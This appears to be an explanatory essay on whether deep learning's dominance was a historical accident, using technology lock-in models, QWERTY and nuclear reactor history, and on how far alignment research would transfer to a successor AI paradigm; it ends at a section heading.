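# Was the rise of deep learning an accident, and would alignment research survive its replacement?

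## What the deep learning paradigm is, and the two questions about it

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by adjusting a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, called a neural network, to fit large amounts of data. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are built this way. The deep learning paradigm is the combination of these networks, large datasets, a training procedure called gradient descent, and the hardware used to run it, which today means graphics chips and similar processors.

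This report asks two questions about deep learning. The first is whether it won because of accidents, such as which chips happened to be cheap, or would have won anyway. The second is whether alignment research would survive if another kind of system replaced deep learning. Alignment researchers have done most of their work on deep learning systems, so some of that work may no longer apply.

### From half a sentence to a chatbot

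Given the unfinished sentence "She filled the kettle and put it on the", a *neural network* trained to complete it takes in the words as numbers, passes them through layers of small units called neurons, and puts out a probability for every word that could come next, perhaps 2% for "stove". Nobody writes the steps in between by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for images in which training may lead the first layers to detect edges and the deeper ones to combine edges into faces.

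A *weight* is a number that sets the strength of one connection between two neurons by multiplying whatever passes along it. A neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where f is a fixed, simple function. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and these store what the network has learned.

*Gradient descent* is the procedure that sets the weights. It uses a measure of the network's error called the loss, which is commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave the right word. If the next word was "stove" and the network gave it a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9. At 50%, it would be 0.7. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then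 repeats the process on more text.

*Backpropagation* is the algorithm that finds those slopes. It runs the network forwards once, then works backwards once from the output layer to the input, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network to measure the difference would take a billion runs for a billion weights.

A *GPU*, or graphics processing unit, is a chip built for video graphics that does many simple calculations at once. Most of the computation in each layer of the kettle network is multiplying a large grid of weights by lists of numbers, and the sums involved can be done at the same time. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that chipmakers had optimised GPUs for small multiplications of this kind, and had given them simpler, more energy-efficient cores and far wider channels to memory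 than an ordinary processor has.

Most large language models use the *transformer*, a network design introduced in 2017. Its central part, attention, computes how much weight to give the other words when processing each word. In the example, the network can use "kettle" when processing "it", which shifts the guess towards things people put kettles on.

*Pretraining* repeats this guessing game over an enormous body of mostly human text. According to Bengio and colleagues, it uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given "How do I descale a kettle?", it may print three more questions, as a forum page would. In *post-training*, developers make the model more helpful by training it on examples of good answers and then applying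 reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they score well with human raters or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Reinforcement learning also improves the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models now produce before an answer. The result is the kind of large language model (LLM) that people use.

By late 2026 these systems are strongest where a computer can check the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task by how long it takes a person. In its original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),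 some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

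### Seven layers, and what "a new paradigm" would replace

People who predict or demand a new paradigm often mean different things by it. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* draws the history of LLMs as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (about 2010) and the transformer (2017) to chains of thought (2024), and asks "how much of a new paradigm do we need?" A successor might share a recent ancestor with today's chatbots or only a very distant one. The tree leaves out hardware, which matters a lot to both questions, so the layers below include it, ordered from the broadest choice to the narrowest.

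| Layer of the paradigm | What a replacement at this layer could be |
|---|---|
| Learned systems | Rules and logic that programmers write by hand |
| Neural networks | Another kind of learner, such as decision trees |
| Training by backpropagation | Evolutionary training |
| Massively parallel digital chips | Neuromorphic hardware |
| Nvidia GPUs and their software | Another maker's parallel chips, such as Google's TPUs |
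| Transformers | Another network design |
| Pretraining on human text, then reinforcement learning | Energy-based models; learning mainly from video or from acting in a simulated world |

Evolution strategies, the best-known form of evolutionary training for large networks, randomly perturb a model's weights and move them towards the perturbations that score best. This removes the need for backpropagation but can leave the network's architecture, such as a transformer, unchanged.

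Neuromorphic hardware imitates features of the brain, such as signalling in brief spikes and keeping memory where the computing is done. It would replace the parallel digital chips and probably disrupt the training layer too, because backpropagation needs smooth slopes, which all-or-nothing spikes lack.

Energy-based models are harder to place in one row. Such a model assigns each candidate answer a number, called its energy, and searches for an answer with low energy. For the kettle sentence, it might score whole endings, whereas an LLM gives probabilities for the next word. A neural network, which can be a transformer, usually still computes the energy, and researchers train it by backpropagation on GPUs. So the change is mostly in the innermost layer, in what the network learns to compute and how the model uses it to produce an answer, though advocates often present it as a break with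 the whole approach.

These cases suggest that the layers are only loosely nested. A change in the middle of the list need not displace everything below it. For example, companies already train transformers on TPUs, without Nvidia's chips. How much alignment work a new paradigm would undo therefore depends on which layers each technique relies on, and a technique may survive a change that looks drastic to an engineer.

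The best-known sceptics about LLMs also expect changes of different sizes. On Astral Codex Ten's reading, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks the first AI of human-level generality may still be a deep learning system but will not be an LLM, which would be a change in the bottom rows of the table. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else, which would partly change the top of the table.

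### Contingent and overdetermined

An outcome is *contingent* if plausible small changes in earlier events would have altered it. It is *overdetermined* if several independent routes led to it, so that removing one would at most have delayed it. These are two ends of a scale. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical contingency* (1997), proposes that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and she counts it a merit of this proposal that it distinguishes causation from necessity. For example, demand for video games funded the chips on which researchers later trained neural networks, so games are among the causes of deep learning's success. But that success may not have been contingent on games, because some other customer might have funded similar chips. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University,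 turns the question of contingency into a test of whether all or most of the paths open at the time converge on the actual outcome.

*Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) describes a scheme of the philosopher Eric Desjardins in which an outcome lies at the end of a chain of turning points. If there are two turning points, each with a probability of 0.5, the outcome has a probability of 0.25, and if the first drops to 0.2, the outcome drops to 0.1. If the outcome can instead be reached by any of three independent routes, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, and closing one route only lowers it to 0.75.

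This calculation assumes that the three routes were independent. If all three needed cheap parallel chips, they were not, and the calculation becomes that of a chain again. Much of the disagreement about deep learning's history is about whether the routes were independent. It also depends on how narrowly one describes the outcome. It could have been close to inevitable that some learned neural network would succeed on some parallel chip, but a matter of luck that it was transformers on Nvidia GPUs.

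The history of an outcome is worth telling even if the outcome was overdetermined. Ereshefsky and Turner borrow the philosopher Kim Sterelny's idea of a "robust process explanation", where the process is long and complicated but the result does not depend on what particular individuals decided. The claim that deep learning would have won anyway is of this type, because it implies that no particular researcher was essential.

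None of this settles whether anything will replace deep learning. The sixty-minute hour is an accident of ancient arithmetic, and nobody has managed to replace it. Oil lamps appeared in so many societies that their invention looks close to inevitable, but electric light still replaced them. Whether deep learning's rise was an accident is a question about the past, and the relevant evidence is what else people could have built at the time and who was working on it. To predict whether it will be replaced, we need to know what rivals can do now, what switching would cost, and whether there is lock-in, where adopters keep choosing a technology because others chose it before.

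The two questions are related in one respect. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. If deep learning won this way, good alternatives may remain untested, which should make replacement more likely. But Hooker also argues that chips specialised for neural networks make it harder to pursue other approaches, which makes replacement less likely. So knowing that deep learning rose by accident would be of little help in predicting whether it will be replaced.

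### Alignment research and its dependence on language models

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Research on it includes training methods that reward the intended behaviour, tests that look for deception or other bad behaviour, and interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Nearly all of this research is now done on LLMs, because they are the most capable general systems and the ones people use, so developers pay to fix their failures. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* guesses that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in the labs' post-training teams, do some form of iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs. LLMs are also convenient to study, because an experimenter can set up a situation by describing it in English. Nobody has an equally capable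 system of another kind to compare them with.

Counts of published papers support the same conclusion. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an LLM to sort 55,794 papers from three large machine-learning conferences and found that safety's share had risen from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457) were the largest topics. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents, whatever they are made of, had 27 papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which covered ten conferences, found that safety work had moved towards attacking and constraining language models, and that agent foundations had shrunk from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, from six of 34 safety papers in 2020 to about eight of 1,282 in 2025, while work on existing models grew.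 Conference counts miss blog posts and preprints, where a good deal of safety research appears.

If another kind of AI replaces deep learning, existing alignment research could carry over in two ways. *Direct transfer* means applying an alignment technique to the new kind of AI, or repeating the technique's experiment on it. *Indirect transfer* means using aligned language models to help build, test and oversee the new kind of AI.

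Direct transfer is already in doubt for some techniques. The *Shallow review* lists a small research programme whose premise is that interpretability and alignment assume "linear algebra on GPUs", and that tools for reading and steering a model's internals would fail on neuromorphic hardware. Transfer may fail even without a change at any of the seven layers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that many current approaches focus on bare LLMs and are unlikely to generalise even to LLM agents, which are the same models with added software that lets them plan and act.

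Indirect transfer requires LLMs that are trustworthy and good enough at the job, but the new system doesn't have to resemble an LLM. The evidence that LLMs meet this requirement is mixed. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, so language models may already be speeding up work on their successors. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. Designing tests for an unfamiliar kind of AI is one of the main jobs that LLMs would have in indirect transfer.

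## How technologies become locked in, and what the critics dispute

The economics of lock-in starts from increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more rewarding to adopt as more people adopt it. Engineers learn from the machines in use and improve the next ones, workers learn to operate the machines, and other firms start to sell parts and training. Some technologies become less rewarding as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because builders use up the best dam sites.

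In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where many people get cars at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first they drive on both sides. Once one side gets well ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the wrong moment, everyone has a strong reason to use it. The winning side need not be the better one, and since the drivers had no preference between the sides, nobody could have predicted the winner from their preferences. Afterwards, no driver can gain by changing sides alone. Economists disagree about how many real technologies won in this way.

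### Arthur's model

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People keep the old machine until it breaks, then must immediately choose A or B and stay with it. Half naturally prefer A (the A-leaners) and half prefer B (the B-leaners). They know exactly what each technology would give them at the moment of choosing, and they take the one that gives them more.

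Suppose the technology a person naturally prefers is worth 3 to them, and each past adoption of a technology adds 0.4 to its payoff. If nA people have already chosen A and nB have chosen B, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Payoff from choosing A | Payoff from choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaner | 3 + 0.4 × nA | 0.4 × nB |
| B-leaner | 0.4 × nA | 3 + 0.4 × nB |

The first person to arrive finds no past adoptions and follows their own taste. The second also follows their own taste, because a difference of 0.4 cannot outweigh a preference worth 3. We only need to track A's lead, nA − nB, which rises by one whenever an A-leaner arrives and falls by one whenever a B-leaner does. Old machines break down in no particular order, so the lead follows a random walk, moving up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game.

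The wandering stops when one technology's lead is large enough that even people who naturally prefer the other choose it. A B-leaner chooses A if 0.4 × nA is more than 3 + 0.4 × nB, which means A must lead by more than 7.5. Adoptions come in whole numbers, so lock-in occurs at a lead of 8. From then on both types choose A, and each adoption makes A more attractive to the next person. Likewise, B locks in if it gets 8 ahead. A random walk between two such barriers eventually reaches one of them, and every later adopter then chooses the same technology.

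Arthur imagines an observer who knows everyone's payoffs and lacks only the order in which the old machines will break down. The observer can predict that one technology will take the market but not which one. Arthur calls these breakdowns "historical small events". They only have to lie outside the observer's account of supply and demand, so they can be large and need not be fundamentally random.

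Only increasing returns allow the order of early events to decide the outcome for good. If returns were diminishing in the same setting, with each past adoption taking 0.4 off a technology's payoff, A-leaners would choose B once A was 8 ahead, pulling the lead back down. The lead could never exceed 8 in either direction. After ten thousand adoptions a lead of 8 is negligible, so A and B would each have about half the market, whatever order people arrived in. If past adoptions made no difference, everyone would follow their own taste, and with equal numbers of each type the market would again split about evenly.

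### When increasing returns produce an accident

The explainer *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* calculates exact odds for this process using an old problem about gamblers who bet one coin at a time until one of them is ruined. When there are equal numbers of A-leaners and B-leaners, A's chance of winning is its current lead plus 8, divided by 16. That gives A a 50% chance with no lead and a 75% chance with a lead of 4.

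If the two types are not equally common, A's chance of winning is (1 − ρ^(lead + 8)) / (1 − ρ^16), where ρ is the share of B-leaners divided by the share of A-leaners. When 70% of adopters naturally prefer A, ρ is 3/7, and A wins about 99.9% of the time when neither technology starts ahead.

| Adopters who naturally prefer A | Head start | Chance that A wins | Average number of adopters before lock-in |
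|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50% | 64 |
| 50% | A ahead by 4 | 75% | 48 |
| 55% | none | 83% | 53 |
| 60% | none | 96% | 37 |
| 70% | none | 99.9% | 20 |
| 70% | B ahead by 4 | 97% | 29 |
| 70% | B ahead by 7 | 57% | 20 |

Increasing returns are the same in every row, and lock-in always happens eventually. But the winner depends on luck only if adopters are almost evenly divided. A 60% majority makes A very likely to win. In the previous section's terms, the outcome is contingent in the top row and close to inevitable in the fifth. So increasing returns alone don't show that a technology won by accident.

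The bottom row surprised me less on reflection than it may at first sight.

When B is 7 ahead, one more B-leaner would lock in B's win, but A still wins more than half the time because the next few arrivals are likely to be A-leaners. But if A had come on the market after B's lead reached 8, it would never have found a buyer, even though 70% of people prefer it.

The outcome also depends on how strongly people hold their preferences and how much each adoption adds to a technology's value. If A-leaners preferred A by 6 instead of 3, they would keep choosing it until B was 16 ahead, and with equal numbers of each type A would win two times in three. If each adoption added 0.1 instead of 0.4, lock-in would come only at a lead of 31, and a 55% majority would win 99.8% of the time instead of 83%, because slower lock-in gives people's preferences more time to outweigh chance.

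Lock-in gets harder to undo with every adoption. A subsidy of 0.3 would win the next B-leaner back to B when A is 8 adoptions ahead, but it would take more than 17 when A is 50 ahead. Arthur concludes that small subsidies for an excluded technology achieve nothing, while large ones risk driving out the dominant technology.

Arthur also describes a case without lock-in, where the gains from adoption eventually run out and two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s because the ring was more efficient but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

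By design, the model's adopters cannot wait to see which technology does better, and they don't try to guess what later adopters will do. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut its price to attract early customers. Arthur thought forecasting might make matters worse, since people who expect a technology to win will adopt it and so help it win. He repeats this point in the abstract of the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The critics think forecasting and ownership usually prevent bad outcomes.

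### David's three conditions

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used the history of the typewriter keyboard to explain why adoption should raise a technology's payoff so strongly in practice. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, and his backer James Densmore developed the QWERTY layout, and the arms maker Remington took on their machine in 1873. It sold poorly at $125. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival typewriters then appeared with other mechanisms and other keyboards, including the "Ideal" layout, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

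David attributes this to the arrival in the late 1880s of touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington's keyboard. Touch typing created three conditions that together lock a technology in.

*Technical interrelatedness* means that the parts of a system are useful only if they fit together. An office's typewriters and its typists' training, for example, were of little use unless the typists had learned the layout on the machines.

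*Economies of scale* here means that the whole system gets cheaper for its users as it spreads. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, trainees had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy the machines.

*Quasi-irreversibility of investment* means that people cannot cheaply recover an investment or convert it to another use. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

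The last condition means that when the parts of a system don't match, the part that costs least to change is the one that changes, whatever its merits. David went further and concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence was that the layout August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s was supposed to be much faster. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

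### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that writers on lock-in move too easily from showing that history mattered to concluding that the market got it wrong. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, and they distinguish three degrees of this dependence.

| Degree | What happened | Is it a market failure? |
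|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects, but no other choice would have been better | No |
| Second | The choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time | No |
| Third | Someone knew, or could have known, of a better and feasible alternative, and people still did not take it | Yes |

Almost everything durable, including languages, laws and factories, is path dependent in the first degree. The second degree covers choices that seemed right at the time but turned out to be mistakes. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that both are common. They argue that only the third degree, an error that people knew about and could have fixed, conflicts with the standard economic view of markets, and that nobody has convincingly documented a case of it.

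Liebowitz and Margolis expect such errors to be rare because a known error is an opportunity for profit. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B's payoff grows faster and overtakes A's after about thirty adoptions. If adopters consider only their own immediate payoffs, they all choose A. But if they can see that hundreds of others will follow, they may all choose B from the beginning. An owner of B can also pay the first few adopters to accept the low early payoff and recover the money from later ones. A patent holder can do this, and so can the landlord of a growing business district. For adopters to make the error of choosing A, somebody must know that B is better and yet fail to make money from it, while the adopters know almost nothing beyond their own next payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this combination very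 restrictive.

Their main historical example is the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS. Arthur had suggested that the worse format might have won. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975. VHS reached the United States in 1977 with a larger cassette, which allowed longer recordings at any given picture quality. It outsold Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. Reviewers found little difference in picture quality. A two-year head start therefore did not save the format that most buyers liked less, which is consistent with the lower rows of the table of odds. Ownership also mattered, because both camps recruited other manufacturers and matched each other's prices.

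One weak point in the argument is the word "feasible". Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a switch like any other cost, so if getting millions of people to move together would cost more than the better standard is worth, keeping the inferior one is not an error. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether a government should intervene, but it makes third-degree cases rare almost by definition, because any inferior standard can be justified if coordinating a switch would cost enough.

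### The defenders' reply

David replied that the critics had read a claim about efficiency into the concept of path dependence. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) defines path dependence as a property of certain contingent, irreversible processes. In an earlier version, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Markets can fail without it, as when a factory pollutes a river, and a path-dependent market can arrive by accident at a good standard.

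This is a fair reply about the concept, but it does not support David's earlier claim that the typewriter industry chose the wrong system, which needs separate evidence. The reply also matters for the history of deep learning, because an outcome can be contingent even if the alternatives were no better. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that markets seldom make remediable errors, many winning technologies could still be accidents of the first or second degree.

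In another defence, Arthur argues that comparing today's winner with a neglected rival is unfair to the rival, because under increasing returns a technology's quality depends partly on how many people have adopted it. In the 1890s steam, electricity and petrol all competed to power cars. Petrol gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of the steam cars of the day. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam system could weigh about as much as a conventional car's and cost no more to fuel.

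Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a similar argument, that electric car batteries would be far better by now if carmakers had spent a century improving them. They call this "hypothetical path dependence" and answer that nobody can know what people would have learned from investments they never made, so such claims can't be proved or disproved. I think both sides are partly right.

The missing century of battery research could have changed the result, but that possibility alone is not evidence that it would have. Partial evidence emerges when a neglected technology finally gets substantial funding, or when another country develops it separately.

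### QWERTY

The early Remington typewriter printed each letter with a metal arm called a typebar. The arms hung in a ring beneath the paper and swung up to strike it. Neighbouring arms tended to jam if a typist used them in quick succession. The ring had 44 arms, 26 of them for letters, so some letters had to be neighbours.

The economist Neil Kay tested how well the layout dealt with this in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011). He searched Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, for pairs of letters that sat on neighbouring arms. QWERTY had 146, about one per thousand words, and half of those came from proper names or from "neighbor", "enjoy" and related words. An alphabetical layout had 5,599. *QWERTY and the search for optimality* (Kay, 2013) gives a count of 2,358 for Dvorak's layout on the same mechanism, about 16 times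 QWERTY's.

These are counts of letter pairs in a book, and nobody observed that many jams on a real machine. Dvorak also designed for the typewriters of the 1930s, which worked differently. Still, the gap is so large that QWERTY looks like a very good solution to Sholes's problem. The popular story that Sholes designed the layout by separating common letter pairs is probably wrong. Kay calculates that a random arrangement would have separated all twelve of the most common pairs about half the time. QWERTY is unusual because the letters it does put side by side, such as X and F, hardly ever occur together in English.

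Kay drew seemingly opposite conclusions from this work. The 2011 paper presents QWERTY as strongly path dependent, a superb solution to a problem that no longer exists. The 2013 paper presents it as the product of creative design rather than an accident of history. The two conclusions can be reconciled. Sholes and Densmore may have designed the layout carefully, and after the jamming problem changed, typists may have kept it for reasons unrelated to its design.

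Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined about six hundred letters, patents and business papers from the Densmore family's collection in the Milwaukee Public Museum. The inventors often wrote about typing speed, which contradicts the legend that they meant to slow typists down, but they wrote almost nothing about the layout. Galbraith and Kay think the inventors were keeping it secret. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the QWERTY keyboard in a drawing but does not claim it, and they argue that a claim would have revealed the principle of pairing letters that rarely occur together.

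That is possible, but the partners' silence is weak evidence that they were keeping a secret, because they would also have said nothing if they had regarded the layout as one minor repair among many. In a letter of November 1872, before Remington had made any of the machines, Densmore reported getting used to a changed keyboard. He thought that it made "but little or no difference", though it was better to have all the machines alike. He already saw the case for a common standard, and apparently cared less about which standard it was.

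The evidence that Dvorak's layout was much better is poor. According to Galbraith and Kay, Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, conducted and wrote the Navy's 1944 study. A 1956 test of 20 typists for the US General Services Administration found that those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and it recommended against switching. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in three ergonomic studies they had cited elsewhere, which put Dvorak's layout ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Kay replied in a 2011 paper that even a small advantage should normally win in a competitive market, so something must have been blocking the layout.

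Trained typists may stay with QWERTY simply because retraining takes time. If relearning takes the equivalent of 100 hours' work, a typist who becomes 5% faster needs about 2,000 hours of typing to make up that time. Beginners are a better test because they have nothing to unlearn. They could gain the 5% without retraining, but the machines they will use at school and at work have QWERTY keyboards. This is David's interrelatedness, and it operates even if the loss from using QWERTY is small.

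Galbraith and Kay object that hardly anyone rearranges their computer keyboard, even though free software now lets them. They take this as a sign that QWERTY survives on its merits. Their comparison found that QWERTY makes good use of alternating hands, which speeds up typing, though they checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common three-letter groups. But free software changes only the user's own keyboard, not their typing habits or the keyboards everyone else uses. QWERTY is therefore a plausible example of lock-in but a poor example of a serious market error, roughly as one would expect if its rivals were only slightly better.

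### Light-water reactors

Nuclear reactors differ in what carries the heat away and in what slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Britain and France began with reactors that used gas and graphite, and Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. More than four in five of the world's power reactors now use light water.

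The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact power source for submarines and backed a design cooled by pressurised water. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. The US government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, so Rickover's organisation adapted a naval design for one, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Westinghouse and General Electric then sold light-water plants to electricity companies, and the American government promoted them in Europe. On Cowan's account, engineers considered light water inferior to other designs for generating electricity, but by the time those designs were ready, light water was too entrenched to displace.

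The Navy had good reasons for its choice. It tried a rival reactor, cooled by liquid sodium, in its second nuclear submarine, and replaced it with a pressurised-water one after a short and troubled service. So the accident, if there was one, was that the requirements of submarines shaped the market for power stations. This fits Arthur's definition of a small event, because submarines lie outside any account of the supply and demand for electricity. It also resembles Sara Hooker's hardware lottery.

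American companies might well have favoured light-water reactors even if the Navy had never chosen them for its submarines. These reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States already had plenty of enrichment capacity, built for nuclear weapons. Britain, France and Canada had much less or none, and chose designs that could run on natural uranium.

Rival designs also had a fairer trial abroad than the American story suggests. Britain opened its gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before Shippingport. It later committed to an advanced gas-cooled design, but the first station ordered, Dungeness B, took from the mid-1960s until 1983 to produce electricity. France had its own gas-cooled reactors and took national pride in them, but abandoned them for light water in 1969. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well enough that several countries bought them, but they never came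 close to dominating the market.

France's decision is the most informative of these, and it fits both accounts. A critic of Cowan can point out that France was an informed buyer with strong reasons to favour its own design, yet it chose light water after comparing the two. A defender can answer that light water already had many American orders by 1969, so France was comparing a technology with a big lead to one without. Britain's troubles are harder for the defender to explain, because decades of support did not make the gas-cooled reactor a clear winner.

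It is also uncertain whether light water was inferior. The physicist Harold Agnew, a prominent advocate of gas-cooled reactors, was by then president of General Atomics, which developed them. His stake in the technology, like Dvorak's in the keyboard he studied, is a reason to want other evidence that light water was inferior, though it doesn't make the claim false. Liebowitz and Margolis raise a more basic difficulty when they discuss Cowan's later model of technologies whose merits nobody knows in advance. Each trial of a technology improves it and also reveals how good it is. People may therefore settle on one before they have learned enough about the others, and afterwards they have no neutral standard for judging which was better.

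There is strong evidence for a naval head start, but much weaker evidence that it left the world's power stations with a worse reactor. If the designs were close in quality, the case resembles the second row of the table of odds, where a head start tips an otherwise even contest.

### Four questions to ask about any winner

*Was a rival ready?* In Arthur's model, a popular technology can recover from almost any deficit unless a competitor locked in before it arrived. Rival keyboards were on sale in the 1880s, while QWERTY's lead was still small. Rival reactors were running in Europe, but none had comparable backing in the United States. Where no rival was ready, the winner's success is weak evidence of its quality compared with later alternatives. The winner may also have been the only practical route at the time, which would make its victory less of an accident.

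Whether a rival technology was better depends on the purpose and the date. QWERTY suited the typewriter of 1873 much better than Dvorak's layout would have, but it may be slightly worse on a modern keyboard. A reactor design can suit a submarine better than a power station. The fairest comparisons come from places where the rival received serious investment, as gas-cooled reactors did in Britain, and from people with no commercial interest in the result.

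Adopting a worse technology is a remediable error only if someone could have known it was worse. Otherwise it is bad luck. A government or a company can buy some of that knowledge by paying for trials of a neglected technology before everyone commits to another. In Cowan's later model, a central planner would pay for these trials, while individual adopters each prefer to let somebody else pay. If nobody ran the trials, the next question is whether they were too expensive or whether no one stood to profit from them.

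The main difficulty in switching keyboards is that people must relearn how to type. Switching reactor designs is difficult because of the trained engineers, fuel plants, safety rules and long-lived power stations already in place. Switching usually gets harder with every adoption, so a change that was easy in 1880 or 1955 could be out of reach twenty years later. How a technology won does not directly affect how hard it is to replace. A rival that is only slightly better is seldom worth the switch, but one that does something the incumbent cannot do at all may find buyers who have nothing to switch from.

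## How neural networks came to be trained on GPUs

People who think deep learning won by accident are likely to point first to its chips. By the end of the 1980s researchers had the main ideas, including backpropagation, which several people had invented separately, and convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Yet neural networks stayed on the margins of AI until about 2012, when one trained on chips designed for video games won a famous contest.

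### What ordinary processors were good at

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write knowledge as rules. A medical program might have a rule to check for meningitis if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck. The computer tests a rule's condition, then jumps to whichever rule applies next. An ordinary processor, or CPU, does this well because it works through varied instructions one after another and each rule needs very little data.

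A neural network does simple arithmetic on a lot of data. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which take up about four megabytes. A good desktop CPU of 2005 might have had half a megabyte of fast memory on the chip, so it had to fetch the weights from main memory, use each one once, and fetch them all again for the next input. Data moved between the processor and main memory along a single channel, so the processor spent much of its time waiting. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker largely blames this "von Neumann bottleneck" for the slow progress of neural networks.

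The computer spends less time waiting for weights if it processes many inputs together, because it can use each weight it fetches for all of them. The calculation becomes a matrix multiplication, one grid of numbers times another, and a chip with hundreds of simple arithmetic units can split the work among them. Desktop CPUs of the time had one or two cores.

CPUs limited the size of neural networks more than their depth, so Hooker goes too far in writing that training networks with several layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". In the 1990s Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten digits, and at one point their system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers but only 60,000 weights.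 When researchers tried larger and more complex images, the results were poor.

Programming languages also favoured rule-based AI. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, which make logical statements easy to write but neural networks awkward. Most neural network researchers wrote in lower-level languages such as C++, and they had few convenient tools before Matlab arrived in 1992 and the Lush and Torch packages in 2002. Hooker doubts that anyone can separate the long popularity of rule-based AI from how well it suited the available tools.

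But the tools were partly a result of that popularity. John McCarthy, a founder of rule-based AI, designed LISP to support his own projects, as Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* recounts. He and the other founders also ran the leading AI laboratories and decided what counted as AI, while many neural network researchers ended up in electrical engineering departments. Neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, and this exclusion would have held them back on any hardware.

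### The neural chips of the 1980s and 1990s

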